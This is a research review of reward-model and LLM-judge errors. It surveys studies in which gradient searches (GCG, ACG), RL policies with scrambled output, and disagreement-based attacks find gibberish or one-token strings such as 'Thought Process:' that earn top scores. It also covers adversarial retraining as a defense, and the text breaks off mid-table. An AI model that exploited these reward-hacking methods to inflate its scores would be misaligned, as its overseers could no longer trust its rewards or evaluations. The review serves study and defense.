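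The mean τ between reward models was 0.55, so two models typically order about 78 percent of pairs the same way. The mean τ between the models and the human ranking was 0.29, or agreement on about 65 percent of pairs, and no model's τ with the human ranking was above 0.39. "Unconditional love" scored highest on five models, but the top answer was "Sports bra" on GRM-Llama3-8B and the book "Gödel, Escher, Bach" on ArmoRM.

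The models agree with each other more than with people, which may mean that they share errors. One possible shared error is their ranking of "Black people", which is around 203rd in the human ranking and 6,591st on average for the models. But the human ranking is a poor standard of true value. The site's users are self-selected, they see pictures, and the question "Which do you rank higher?" leaves open what the ranking is for. They put "Universe" first, while the models put it 320th on average, and it isn't obvious which rank is wrong.

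Reward model scores also agree weakly with human ratings on full-length responses. In *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), a reward model with 70 billion parameters had a rank correlation of 0.25 with human ratings on 500 examples. The correlation was 0.11 on the 325 examples where the human raters disagreed most. Some of that drop is unavoidable, because an average of conflicting ratings is a less certain target.

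Differences in training data cannot fully explain why reward models disagree. In *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025), ten reward models were trained independently on the same data, and the variance of their scores for a given response averaged more than 4. That is a standard deviation of roughly 2 points, though differences in the models' arbitrary zero points may account for part of it. Disagreement also limits how much optimizing against one model raises scores on another. In *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment* (2026), steering a policy with a Skywork model built on Qwen raised the policy's scores on a different reward model, UltraRM-13B, by less than steering with the Llama version did. The Qwen version also disagreed with UltraRM more often.

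### Biases from the base model

The models that scored "freedom" and "LOVE" highest come from the same developer and were trained on the same preference data, but one is built on Llama and the other on Gemma. In their 2026 paper, Christian and colleagues tested whether the difference in top tokens is systematic. They used 54 versions of the question, half about the best thing and half about the worst, and a psychological dictionary of words for agency (individual goals, such as "success") and communion (relationships, such as "friends").

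On the positive questions, Llama-based reward models ranked agency words higher than Gemma-based ones did, and Gemma-based models ranked communion words higher. The pattern reversed on the negative questions. Among the ten highest-scoring tokens, the Gemma-based models had on average five communion words and no agency words, while the Llama-based models had 3.7 communion words and 2.3 agency words. The base models' next-token probabilities showed the same split before any preference training.

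They then trained reward models from both base models with identical data and settings. With about 77,000 preference pairs, the gap narrowed early in training but stopped narrowing about a third of the way through. With around 100,000 pairs from another dataset, it mostly closed. Reward models built on Qwen leaned towards communion even more than those built on Gemma, and 100,000 pairs did not close their gap. The gap also remained in the "freedom" and "LOVE" models, whose developer trained them on more than 630,000 pairs with a method that deliberately preserves much of the base model.

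"Freedom" and "love" are both good answers, but which one gets the top score depends partly on the choice of base model, which has nothing to do with the preferences in the data.

In one part of their 2026 work, Christian and colleagues wanted to use the difference between two language models as a reward. They scored each token by log(π₂/π₁), where π₁ and π₂ are the probabilities that the two models give it. Direct preference optimization relies on a score of this form. But for tokens that neither model would ever write, both probabilities are tiny and their ratio can be enormous, so these tokens got some of the most extreme scores. Multiplying each score by the token's average probability under the two models fixed this. In the comparison of a small Llama model with a small Gemma model, "Freedom" then ranked first out of 85,517 tokens and "Love" second to last, ahead of only a formatting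 mark.

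## Searching for high scores with gradients

Random sampling will almost certainly miss strings with extreme scores if they are rare enough. Gemma's vocabulary of 256,000 tokens allows about 1.7 × 10¹⁶ three-token strings. Even if a million of those had extreme scores, a random sample of 30,000 would have about a two-in-a-million chance of containing one.

A search program finds higher-scoring strings than random sampling does because it uses the scores so far to choose which strings to score next. If a reward model's weights are public, the program can also use gradients, which indicate how small changes to the text would affect the score.

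### Greedy coordinate gradient

The best-known method of this kind is greedy coordinate gradient (GCG). Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, introduced it to find strings that make chat models comply with requests they would normally refuse. Researchers still use it, for example in *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026). As *Demystifying optimized prompts in language models* (2025) describes, the search starts from an arbitrary string with a fixed number of tokens. It then repeats four steps:

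1. Compute a gradient for every token position.
2. Use the gradients to make a shortlist of promising replacements at each position.
3. Pick some of these swaps at random and test each one by running the model on the changed string.
4. Keep the best of the tested strings and start again from there.

The gradient exists because a token enters the network as a list of zeros with a single 1 at that token's place in the vocabulary. The network's arithmetic works for other numbers too, so the program can calculate the effect of a tiny increase in any entry. If F is the quantity to raise and g(i, v) is its gradient for token v at position i, then replacing token a with token b changes F by roughly

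ΔF ≈ g(i, b) − g(i, a)

A 20-token string with Gemma's vocabulary has about 5.1 million possible single-token swaps. One forward and one backward pass through the network are enough to estimate how each swap would change the score.

The estimates are rough because a gradient describes tiny changes, while a swap replaces a whole token. GCG therefore uses gradients only to choose candidates. Suppose the current token has a gradient of 0.2 and two candidates have 1.5 and 0.9. The estimated gains are 1.3 and 0.7, but when the program scores the two new strings, the first might lose 0.4 points and the second gain 0.5, so the program would keep the second.

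Testing the candidate strings takes most of the time. *Accelerating Greedy Coordinate Gradient and General Prompt Optimization via Probe Sampling* (Zhao, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) gives 512 as the usual number of candidates per step. With Llama 2 7B-chat as the target, a step took about 9 seconds on one Nvidia A100 chip, so the paper's standard run of 500 steps takes about 77 minutes and tests 256,000 strings. A random sample of the same size would reach only 12.5 nats, the natural log of 256,000.

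### From a phrase to a reward

In the original version, F is the log-probability that a chat model begins its reply with an agreeable phrase such as "Sure, here is", and the searched string is part of the user's message. To search a reward model, the experimenter follows the same four steps but puts the string in place of the response and uses the reward model's score as F.

Christian and colleagues made this change with a squared-error loss, which measures how far the score is from a target. If the target is higher than any score the search can reach, getting closer to it is the same as raising the score. With a very low target, the program searches for the lowest-scoring response instead.

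When the search targets a high reward instead of a particular phrase, it loses a natural stopping point. A phrase's probability can't exceed 1, and anyone can see whether the chat model produced the phrase. Rewards have no known maximum, so we can't tell how much higher the search could have gone.

### Local maxima and lower bounds

GCG changes one token at a time, so it can get stuck at a local maximum, a string that no single swap improves. Suppose a reward model scores "New York" higher than "San Francisco". A search that starts from "San Francisco" must first go through "New Francisco" or "San York", which both probably score worse. Choosing candidates at random helps a little, as does moving to the best tested candidate even when it scores lower than the current string. But the next step may undo that move. Christian and colleagues found that the original algorithm tends to loop in this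 way on strings of two to five tokens, and they used a modified version.

The score of a string found by search is a lower bound on the maximum score, and anyone with the weights can check it by scoring the string again. The search doesn't give an upper bound, because it tests only a few hundred thousand strings, and the number of possible strings has dozens or hundreds of digits.

Searches for a specific phrase give some idea of how far a search can fall short, because success is easy to check. Zou and colleagues tried to make the chat model Vicuna produce 100 specific harmful strings word for word. GCG succeeded on 88. AutoPrompt, an older method that differs mainly in choosing in advance which token position to change at each step, succeeded on 25. Two methods that search over continuous blends of tokens succeeded on none. A researcher with only those two methods might have concluded that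 no such inputs existed.

To make GCG faster, Zhao, Zheng and colleagues used a small language model to discard weak candidates. This also raised the success rate on harmful requests from 69 to 81 percent for Llama 2 7B-chat. They suspect that the extra randomness helped, as it would if the original search often stopped at local maxima.

### A search on Starling 7B-alpha

Kwa and colleagues searched for scores beyond the range of their random samples. They considered GCG but chose a faster variant from Haize Labs, accelerated coordinate gradient (ACG). They ran it against Starling 7B-alpha on strings of 133 tokens for 1,000 iterations, which took eight hours, with only three replacements shortlisted per position. One setting, probably the number of tokens changed at each step, fell from 9 to 2 during the run. Changing several tokens at once would let the search escape some local maxima that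 single swaps cannot.

The best string scored 2.2377, against an average of 0.3329 for Llama 2-chat. The string's log-probability under Llama 2-chat was about −1,340 nats, or roughly −10.1 per token, which is close to the −10.4 per token for tokens drawn uniformly from the model's vocabulary of 32,000. A policy that wrote this string often would therefore have a large KL divergence from Llama 2-chat.

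Kwa and colleagues concluded that the rewards found were small. The string scored 1.9 points above the chat model's average, so under the Bradley-Terry formula people should prefer it to an average text 87 percent of the time. If the string is gibberish, as its log-probability suggests, that score is a real error, but a modest one compared with the extreme scores that a heavy tail would allow. The average may also be easy to beat, because it probably comes from the 16,000 sampled texts, which are far from ideal answers.

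The small result, 2.24, is weak evidence for a light tail, because even a light tail predicts a much higher maximum among the roughly 10⁵⁹⁹ strings of 133 tokens. If their scores followed a Gaussian even in the extreme tail, the highest would be about 52 standard deviations above the mean. The paper does not give the standard deviation for strings of this length, but 2.24 is probably far below that maximum. Either the scores level off much earlier than a Gaussian would, or the search stopped far below the highest score.

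Kwa and colleagues acknowledge the second possibility, writing that they cannot rule out a tail heavy enough to cause trouble in some situations and that more powerful optimization would give better evidence. In a footnote, they suggest that better methods might find heavy-tailed rewards in open reward models. They say this could be one reason Gao, Schulman and Hilton of OpenAI saw true quality fall under strong optimization, since independent, light-tailed errors would not cause that fall.

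### A search on a small Gemma reward model

Christian and colleagues ran their search on GRM-Gemma2-2B, one of the ten models for which they had scored every single-token response. They began with strings of two and three tokens and the same questions, which asked for an answer "in one word". For longer strings, up to about 20 tokens, they dropped that phrase and asked "What is the best thing ever?" The table gives the extremes for the positive questions.

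| Length | Question | Highest score | Lowest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 token (every token scored) | greatest thing, in one word | 4.56 | −9.63 |
| 3 tokens (search) | greatest thing, in one word | 9.45 | −12.59 |
| Up to about 20 tokens (search) | best thing | 9.68 | −16.97 |

The highest-scoring three-token string was "** LIFE.", where the asterisks are the code for bold type. Another search returned "** LOVE **", which scored 9.05. The highest-scoring longer string includes praise for "authentic Love" and ends "Keep it imperfections beautiful Cheers friend!" These strings are ungrammatical but on topic, so they may deserve part of their score. The lowest-scoring strings were mostly code fragments and stray formatting, which deserve low scores because they are bad answers.

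More worryingly, the word "Jews" appeared in some of the lowest-scoring short strings, both for prompts about the greatest thing ever and for prompts about the worst. This is consistent with the low scores that names of minorities received as single tokens.

For the question about the worst thing ever, the highest-scoring short answers included "despair **", and the best longer strings scored 7.67 and 7.52. One of the longer strings contains the phrase "Never measurable" and ends with "This famous response WINS!" Christian and colleagues note that the top scores were generally lower than for the positive questions. But the zero point can differ between prompts, so this gap does not show that the reward model scores answers to negative questions more harshly.

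Christian and colleagues do not report the score of a good ordinary answer alongside these results, which limits what the results show. They could have given the score of a sensible reply that some searches started from, which said that there is no objectively best thing and that everyone has their own preferences.

The answer "LOVE" scored 4.56, which is 4.5 points lower than "** LOVE **" scored on the same question. With that gap, the Bradley-Terry formula predicts that people would choose the version with asterisks 99 percent of the time, although the two answers say the same thing. Even if people chose it 75 percent of the time, the true gap would be only 1.1 points, and the reward errors on the two answers would differ by 3.4. The plain word may score too low, the decorated one too high, or both. This is firmer evidence of error than the record score of 9.68, for which the published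 numbers allow no such comparison.

The searches over longer strings probably fell well short of the maximum. Going from three tokens to about 20 multiplies the number of possible strings by more than 10⁸⁰, yet the best score rose by only 0.23 points. The question also changed, which may have shifted all scores, but the lowest score fell by 4.4 points. The result also depended on the starting point. The search reached 9.68 from a row of x's, and 9.34 from the ordinary reply, which is about as long, with a very different string.

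### Comparing the two searches

The two searches differ in almost every respect that could affect the result.

| | Starling 7B-alpha | GRM-Gemma2-2B |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 7 billion | 2 billion |
| Method | ACG | Modified GCG |
| String length | 133 tokens | 2 to about 20 tokens |
| Question to answer | None described | Best, greatest or worst thing |
| Budget | 1,000 iterations, 8 hours | Not reported |
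| Highest score | 2.24 | 9.68 |
| Available comparison | 0.33, average for Llama 2-chat | 4.56, best one-token answer |

The raw scores don't show which model is easier to fool, because each model has its own zero point. Distances from the comparison scores are a slightly better measure. Starling's best string scores 1.9 points above an average text, while the best three-token string on the Gemma model scores 4.9 points above the best single token. But a point may mean different things on the two models, and the comparison texts are of different kinds. The searched strings also differ in value, since "** LIFE." answers its question and the Starling string had no question to answer.

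### Gradient searches on newer reward models

In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) ran gradient searches on three newer models, all process reward models, which score each step of a mathematical solution. They took eight flawed solutions to problems from AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition, and searched for one string of up to 100 tokens that would raise the average score when added to all eight. They optimized a blend of tokens at each position and gradually forced each blend towards a single token, instead of using GCG.

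| Process reward model | Average score without the string | Best average score with it |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork-o1-Open-PRM-1.5B | 0.237 | 0.954 |
| Skywork-o1-Open-PRM-7B | 0.287 | 0.352 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 0.658 | 0.437 |

The string for the smallest model also worked on eight flawed solutions from the following year's competition, raising their average score from 0.305 to 0.924, so it was close to universal for that kind of text. The strings for this model were mostly mathematical connectives, such as "Therefore" and "Thus", and formatting tokens.

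Tiwari and colleagues interpret the other two results as showing that the larger Skywork model is partly robust and the Qwen model fully resistant. The evidence for this is thin, because their method belongs to the same family as the blend-based searches that never succeeded in Zou and colleagues' comparison. Its failures may therefore be due more to the method than to the models. On the larger Skywork model, the search even ended slightly lower with 100 tokens (0.346) than with 50 (0.352).

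The Qwen search was also limited because that model's score for a solution is the score of its worst step, and the search could only insert tokens before a solution that still contained its mistake. When Tiwari and colleagues later let a policy write the whole response, reinforcement learning reached a score of 1.0 with a sentence that contained no mathematics. The low result from the gradient search was therefore a valid but very loose lower bound on the model's maximum score.

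Scores on these process reward models cannot exceed 1, so their errors cannot have a heavy tail, however easy the models are to fool. Starling and the Skywork-Reward-V2 series have no such limit, and Skywork-Reward-V2 is much newer. Zhang and colleagues used reinforcement learning, without gradients from the reward model, to find gibberish that scored far above GPT-5's answers on Skywork-Reward-V2.

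## Searching for high scores with reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning can search for high-scoring text without access to the reward model's weights, because it needs only the score of each response. The procedure is the same as in RLHF, but the experimenter is looking for the highest-scoring text, whatever its quality.

Reinforcement learning produces a policy that can generate any number of high-scoring responses, including to new prompts, whereas a gradient search produces a single string.

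### A policy with scrambled output

Ordinary policies are badly suited to finding gibberish, because training can reinforce only what the policy writes and a chat model hardly ever writes gibberish. Zhang and colleagues got around this by letting the policy write ordinary text and having a program replace every token with an unrelated one before the reward model scored it. "The dog ran home" might reach the reward model as a piece of Turkish, a function name, a bracket and a Chinese character. The replacement rule never changes, so the policy can learn from the scores alone which of its own tokens to write.

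They tried two kinds of scrambling. In the first, the policy and the reward model came from different model families, so the same token number stood for different text in each. In the second, both used the same vocabulary, and a random table shuffled it. The policies were Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B, and the reward models were the two Skywork-Reward-V2 models that had given random strings low scores. The Llama-based reward model ranks first on RewardBench 2, and the Qwen-based one sixth.

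During training, the policy wrote eight responses to each prompt, each up to 2,048 tokens long. Training used no KL penalty, which would have kept the policy close to its starting point. The test used the same 100 prompts and GPT-5 answers as the test of random strings, again with eight responses per prompt.

| Reward model | Scrambling | Gibberish, mean | GPT-5, mean | Gibberish that beat GPT-5 |
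|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama version | Different vocabularies | +33.64 | +17.48 | 97.6% |
| Llama version | Random table | +43.78 | +17.48 | 100% |
| Qwen version | Different vocabularies | +16.86 | +8.12 | 97.9% |
| Qwen version | Random table | +14.81 | +8.12 | 92.9% |

The largest gap is 26.3 points, which under the Bradley-Terry formula gives GPT-5's answer about a 1 in 260 billion chance of being preferred to the gibberish. If people would choose GPT-5's answer 999 times in 1,000, it should score 6.9 points higher than the gibberish, so the reward error on the gibberish exceeds the error on the answer by 26.3 + 6.9, or about 33 points. The gaps on the Qwen version are smaller, but even the smallest (6.7 points) gives GPT-5's answer only a 1 in 800 chance.

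One test prompt is a request for a five-sentence story about a girl and her dog. The Qwen version gave GPT-5's story 14.38 and gave 15.56 to a response made of Turkish and Chinese fragments, punctuation and bits of code such as "LoginPage".

These policies also scored high consistently. In the first run in the table, the lowest of a prompt's eight scores averaged 32.16 and the highest 35.01, which implies a standard deviation of about 1 point. The failures were concentrated on a few prompts. On the Qwen version with the random table, 57 of the 800 responses failed to beat GPT-5, and 48 of those came from six prompts on which all eight responses failed. GPT-5's answers to those six prompts may have scored unusually well.

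Before training, ordinary answers scrambled with the random table averaged −18.15 on the Llama version, so that policy gained about 62 points. In Zhang and colleagues' training curves for the runs with different vocabularies, the mean score started at about −17 on the Llama version and −15 on the Qwen version. On the Llama version, it rose slowly for about 500 steps, then climbed quickly and passed GPT-5's mean within 1,500 steps.

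The high-scoring text for the Llama version consisted largely of reserved tokens, which are placeholders that ordinary text never contains. The reward model had probably learned almost nothing about them. The scrambling rule may also have made them more common, because the policy's vocabulary was larger than the reward model's and the rule mapped all the surplus tokens to the last token on the reward model's list. A developer could easily filter out reserved tokens, but that would not help much with the Qwen version, where the gibberish was mostly ordinary word fragments and code.

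### The jump at full length

Zhang and colleagues also truncated the strings for the Llama version at intervals of 256 tokens and scored the shortened text. The mean score was below GPT-5's at every length up to 1,792 tokens. It was about +7 at 1,792 tokens and above +30 at the full 2,048, so the last eighth of the text added more than 23 points.

They interpret this as a failure that depends on length. That may be right, but the test cannot rule out two other explanations. First, a reward model computes its score from its internal state after the last token, so a shortened string is a different input with a different ending. Second, training scored only finished responses, so nothing pushed up the scores of their beginnings. Perhaps the last 256 tokens would score just as well alone, or a policy trained with a limit of 1,024 tokens would find strings that score +30 at that length. Testing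 either possibility would take little compute compared with the original training run.

Whatever the cause of the jump, the scores of shortened versions of these strings are a poor guide to the scores of the full strings. A search that built up text piece by piece and kept the best-scoring beginnings would probably have discarded these strings, since their first 1,000 tokens score low or below zero. A developer who scored responses while the policy was still writing them would have seen nothing unusual until near the end.

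In other directions, the region of high scores must be fairly broad. The policy samples its tokens from its learned probabilities, so its eight responses to a prompt usually differ, yet their scores stay within about 3 points of each other. Tiwari and colleagues tried to measure this kind of breadth on process reward models by changing searched strings slightly and calculating the volume under the resulting surface of scores. For 100-token strings on the smallest Skywork model, the volume was 1.49, compared with 0.69 around random tokens. But it is not clear what this volume captures, because it was even larger (1.57) on the Qwen model, where the gradient search had failed to raise the score at all.

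### Process reward models under rising pressure

Process reward models grade each step of a solution, so it should be harder for a policy to score well with text that merely looks good overall. Tiwari and colleagues tested this at three levels of pressure. They first edited existing solutions without search, then ran the gradient search, and finally trained a policy with the scores as its reward.

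For the first level, GPT-4o made eight kinds of edit to solutions from a public benchmark. Four kinds, such as rephrasing or adding words, left the mathematics intact. The other four should have lowered the score. The table gives the average change in score on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Edit | Skywork-o1-Open-PRM-7B | Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Four harmless edits | −0.02 to −0.04 | −0.01 to −0.03 |
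| Solution paired with another question | −0.20 | −0.32 |
| Numbers in the question changed | −0.45 | −0.85 |
| Invented assumption added | −0.15 | −0.78 |
| Question removed | −0.20 | −0.07 |

Harmless edits had little effect on either model's scores, as they should, but both models responded much less consistently to harmful ones. Tiwari and colleagues conclude that such models detect fluent reasoning but do not verify it. Some of the evidence is weak. Their example of an invented assumption only adds a needless remark that two numbers are greater than 20 to an otherwise unchanged step, so a small penalty seems reasonable. The paper also contradicts itself on swapped questions. Its text describes the Skywork model as reliably strict and the Qwen model as lenient, but their average scores differ slightly in the opposite direction.

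The second level, gradient search, had fooled the smallest Skywork model but not the Qwen model. For the third level, Tiwari and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on AIME 2024 problems, using only the process reward model's score as the reward. With the Qwen reward model, the score reached 1.0 within 100 steps and accuracy fell to zero. The policy had learned to answer every problem with "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step." This reward model scores a solution by its worst step, and a sentence that makes no mathematical claim has no wrong step. In a narrow sense, the reward model worked as trained, and the error came from using its score to measure the whole answer.

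With the smallest Skywork model, the score rose from about 0.1 to above 0.8, while accuracy never exceeded 4 percent. The policy wrote elaborate but wrong solutions. Tiwari and colleagues tested how much of the gain came from style by having solutions to problems from the following year's competition rephrased with the mathematics unchanged. On those problems, the original policy's solutions averaged 0.246, the trained policy's averaged 0.641, and the trained policy's rephrased solutions averaged 0.472. So 0.169 of the 0.395-point gain, or 43 percent, disappeared when the wording changed. A general penalty for rephrased text is unlikely to explain the drop, since rephrasing lowered the scores of ordinary solutions by only about 0.02 points on the larger Skywork model.

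The remaining 57 percent may reflect the choice of steps rather than their wording. It is not evidence of better reasoning, because hardly any of the solutions were correct. AIME problems are very hard for a policy with 1.5 billion parameters, so even a perfect reward model would have had few correct solutions to reinforce. The experiment shows that the score can rise substantially without a rise in accuracy, but it doesn't show what would happen with a policy that often solves the problems.

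*Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) reports a similar collapse with a larger policy. Reinforcement learning with a conventionally trained process reward model broke down after about 30 iterations. The policy's responses suddenly became very short, its KL divergence rose sharply, and it began to output only line breaks. Training remained stable for substantially longer with a second reward model that differed only in being trained without step labels.

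It can be hard to tell whether changing a free-form solution made it worse. *Quality-Diversity Stress Tests for Process Reward Models* (2026) therefore considers only cases with a verified change in correctness, and checks whether the altered reasoning scores higher. Since the altered reasoning is known to be worse in these cases, any gain in score must be an error.

### Readable attacks from disagreement

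A response can also fool a reward model while remaining mostly readable. Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, looked for such responses with a method called Adv-RM, which treats disagreement between two reward models as a sign of error. It rewards a policy for responses that the target scores highly and the other model scores poorly:

reward = U₁ − λU₂, if U₁ is above the target's average score for ordinary responses to that prompt

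U₁ is the target's score, U₂ is the other model's, and λ is around 10. Responses below the threshold get a much lower reward. The large λ matters because two reward models can both rate a response favorably and differ only in how favorably. In a test where a third, larger reward model stood in for human opinion, the attack succeeded 93 percent of the time with the large λ, but only 16 percent with equal weights.

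The targets were three of the best reward models of early 2025, with 27, 70 and 340 billion parameters. Four annotators compared the attacks with other responses to the same prompts, making 50 comparisons for each method and target. An attack counted as a success if the target scored it higher than the other response but the annotators judged it worse.

| Target | Adv-RM | Ordinary reinforcement learning, run too long |
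|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 100% | 20% |
| Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Reward | 83% | 24% |
| Nemotron-4-340B-Reward | 79% | 18% |

Each target had a different weakness. The Skywork model gave high scores to responses that only repeated the prompt, the 70-billion-parameter model to long texts with gibberish in the middle, and the largest model to text without punctuation. The attacks transferred weakly to the Skywork model and not at all between the two Nemotron models.

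### Comparison with gradient search

The gains that Zhang and colleagues found are much larger than those from the 2024 gradient search by Kwa and colleagues.

| | Kwa and colleagues | Zhang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model | Starling 7B-alpha | Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B |
| Method | Gradient search for one string | Reinforcement learning with scrambled output |
| Access needed | Weights | Scores only |
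| Length | 133 tokens | Up to 2,048 tokens |
| Budget | 1,000 iterations, 8 hours on one chip | About 1,500 training steps |
| Comparison text | Average Llama 2-chat text | GPT-5 answers |
| Gain over comparison text | 1.9 points | 16.2 and 26.3 points |

The contrast is sharper because GPT-5's answers are much harder to outscore than short texts by Llama 2-chat. But everything else in the table differs too, and no study has changed one factor at a time. The reward model alone could explain the result, since Starling may have no errors as large as Skywork's, or its scores may cover a narrower range.

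Length probably contributed. There are far more possible strings of 2,048 tokens than of 133, and the strings that the Skywork model scored highly got low scores when cut to half their length. But those strings had been optimized at full length, so this does not rule out short gibberish that scores just as high.

The number of strings scored is a less convincing explanation. If the batch size of 64 in Zhang and colleagues' settings counts prompts, each training step scored 512 responses, and 1,500 steps scored about 768,000, only three times as many as a standard GCG run. It may matter more that GCG keeps one swap per step, so 1,000 steps could not replace every token in a 2,048-token string, whereas a policy can change the whole text from one step to the next. That also makes the policy less likely to get stuck at a local maximum.

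Reinforcement learning does not always find extreme scores. The policy in the last column of the Adv-RM table started from fluent text and trained for 240 steps, three times as long as was useful. Bukharin and colleagues found that it still often wrote good responses with minor quirks, such as too much formatting. Zhang and colleagues' policy trained for more steps, without a KL penalty, and started from text that was already gibberish to the reward model.

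Tiwari and colleagues came closest to a direct comparison by using both reinforcement learning and gradient search on the same two process reward models. Reinforcement learning did far better on the Qwen model, and gradient search did somewhat better on the small Skywork model (0.954 against a little over 0.8). However, the tasks were different, because the gradient search had to add tokens to a flawed solution while the policy could write any text.

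Two experiments would settle much of this: running a gradient search over 2,048 tokens on the Skywork model, and training a scrambled policy against Starling with a 133-token limit.

### Retraining on the attacks

One defense is to add the attacks to the reward model's training data. Bukharin and colleagues paired each attack with an ordinary response to the same prompt and labeled the ordinary response as preferred. They added about 1,000 of these pairs to the training data and trained a new reward model from scratch, then attacked the new model and repeated the process. After two rounds, the attack no longer worked.

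They did this with reward models of 8 billion parameters, not with the three large targets. Policies trained on the hardened reward models kept improving on the initial policy for two to three times as many steps as usual. Their peak quality rose only slightly, so the main benefit was that training went wrong later. Hardening barely changed the reward model's *RewardBench* score (84.0, up from 83.3). Adding more than about 1,000 pairs made the resulting policies worse, which Bukharin and colleagues attribute to a lack of variety among the attacks. The whole procedure took 672 hours of A100 chip time, compared with 224 for ordinary RLHF.

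*Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) later reported similar benefits. Policies trained on reward models hardened by a combination of methods tended to stay closer to their starting point, measured by KL divergence per token, than policies trained on the unhardened model. With the strongest hardening, they also produced better responses.

In *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models*, Juneja, Nathani and Wang (2025) applied the idea to mathematics. They trained one model to turn correct steps into wrong ones that the process reward model would accept, and trained the process reward model to catch them. When the resulting reward model guided other models through problems, their accuracy was on average 3.4 percentage points higher than with the strongest earlier training method. Simple averages of the published benchmark scores for four of those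 models give smaller gains, about 2 to 3 points. These figures measure how useful the reward model is on real attempts at a problem, not how well it resists text with no mathematics in it.

Adv-RM can find an error only if the second reward model does not share it. Bukharin and colleagues acknowledge this limit, which could be serious if reward models share many errors. They also tested the hardened models mainly against the attack that supplied the training data. Nobody has reported whether such a model would resist scrambled gibberish, which looks nothing like an unpunctuated response. Zhang and colleagues list adversarial training against their own attack as future work.

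## Short strings that LLM judges accept as correct answers

Many LLM judges can accept a colon, a blank space or the words "Thought process:" as the correct solution to a mathematics problem, even though they are given the reference answer. These strings are much shorter than the text that fooled the Skywork reward models, which was about 2,000 tokens of gibberish generated by a specially trained policy.

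*One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao et al.) describes a training run that exposed this weakness by accident. The run trained Qwen2.5-7B on 30,000 questions, with Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct as the judge. During training, the responses shrank to fewer than 30 tokens and the KL divergence from the starting policy rose sharply. On 5,000 other questions, the trained policy wrote "Thought Process:" and nothing else 94.26 percent of the time, and "Let's solve this problem step by step." another 3 percent. The judge marked about 90 percent of these responses correct. The paper also lists "Solution" as one of the policy's openers, but its breakdown of the outputs, which covers 99 percent of them, doesn't include that word.

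The training included a KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.01, which was too small to prevent this. Even for a string that started out at one in a million, always writing it would cost only about 0.14 (0.01 × 13.8 nats), while the string earns about 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1. (The run also normalised its rewards, so the exact trade-off was different.)

### Ten strings on five datasets

Zhao and colleagues then tested ten universal strings on other judges. Four were a blank space, a full stop, a comma and a colon. The others were "Thought process:", "Let's solve this problem step by step.", "Solution", and the Chinese, Japanese and Spanish words for "solution". They submitted each string as the whole response to about 18,000 questions from five datasets. Two datasets cover general subjects and three cover mathematics: GSM8K (grade school), MATH (high school) and AIME (competition problems).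 No string contains an answer, so every "yes" from a judge is a false positive.

In the table, the average covers all ten strings and five datasets, and the worst case is the highest rate for any one string on any one dataset. The last column gives each judge's accuracy on VerifyBench, a public, human-labeled test of judges.

| Judge | Average false positive rate | Worst case | VerifyBench accuracy |
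|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA3-70B | 80.6% | 95.1% | 92.5% |
| LLaMA3-8B | 76.9% | 92.0% | 80.0% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 66.8% | 90.9% | 94.3% |
| GPT-4o | 14.6% | 53.6% | 94.2% |
| Omni-Judge | 14.3% | 54.1% | 80.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 12.6% | 31.0% | 89.1% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 12.4% | 57.7% | 95.0% |
| General-Verifier | 9.7% | 87.0% | 67.7% |
| OpenAI o1 | 6.0% | 37.3% | 95.7% |
| Multi-sub RM | 1.1% | 11.5% | 95.0% |
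| Master-RM-32B | 0.8% | 5.4% | 95.2% |
| Master-RM-7B | 0.1% | 2.9% | 94.5% |

The general-purpose judges had instructions to answer "no" if a solution was unclear, incomplete or ambiguous, but LLaMA3-70B accepted a blank space as correct on 95.1 percent of the AIME problems.

A judge's accuracy on ordinary answers does not reliably predict how often it accepts worthless strings. Qwen2.5-72B and GPT-4o have almost the same accuracy on VerifyBench, but Qwen2.5-72B accepted these strings more than four times as often.

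The rates also depend heavily on the string and the dataset, so a judge that looks safe on one may fail badly on another. General-Verifier accepted "Thought process:" on 87 percent of AIME problems but a full stop on none. GPT-4o's average rate was 21.5 percent on GSM8K and 3.6 percent on AIME, while Claude 4's was 4.7 percent on GSM8K and 28.2 percent on AIME.

Blocking the known strings would not help much, because similar ones are easy to find. Zhao and colleagues searched 1.5 million sentences and words for text close in meaning to three of their English strings. GPT-4o accepted one of the results, "Let's do this step by step.", as a correct answer to half of the GSM8K problems.

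### Size, reasoning and the question

A larger judge can accept these strings more often than a smaller one. Among seven sizes of Qwen2.5, the smallest (0.5 billion parameters) had the lowest false positive rate, but its verdicts on ordinary answers agreed with human verdicts little better than chance. The false positive rate rose sharply at 1.5 and 3 billion parameters, was low again at 7 and 14 billion, and rose again at 32 and 72 billion.

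Zhao and colleagues suspect that the largest models solve the question themselves and compare their solution with the reference, ignoring the response. They occasionally saw Claude 4 do this. To test the idea, they removed the question from the prompt, leaving only the response and the reference. The average rate at which Qwen2.5-72B accepted the short strings fell from 87.6 to 0 percent on GSM8K, from 78.7 to 2.8 percent on MATH, and from 54.0 to 0 percent on AIME.

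This result fits the explanation but isn't specific to large models, since Qwen2.5-7B's rate on GSM8K also fell by about 95 percent, from 12.8 to 0.7 percent. Removing the question helped much less on NaturalReasoning, a general dataset with open-ended answers, where the larger model's rate fell from 62.3 to 50.1 percent. Zhao and colleagues recommend removing the question for mathematics. For open-ended answers, a judge often needs the question to decide whether two answers mean the same thing.

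They also had four judges reason step by step before deciding, and took the majority verdict from five samples. The table shows average false positive rates for direct verdicts and for reasoning combined with voting.

| Judge | GSM8K, direct | GSM8K, reasoning | MATH, direct | MATH, reasoning | AIME, direct | AIME, reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 12.8% | 87.6% | 22.1% | 51.6% | 3.9% | 4.2% |
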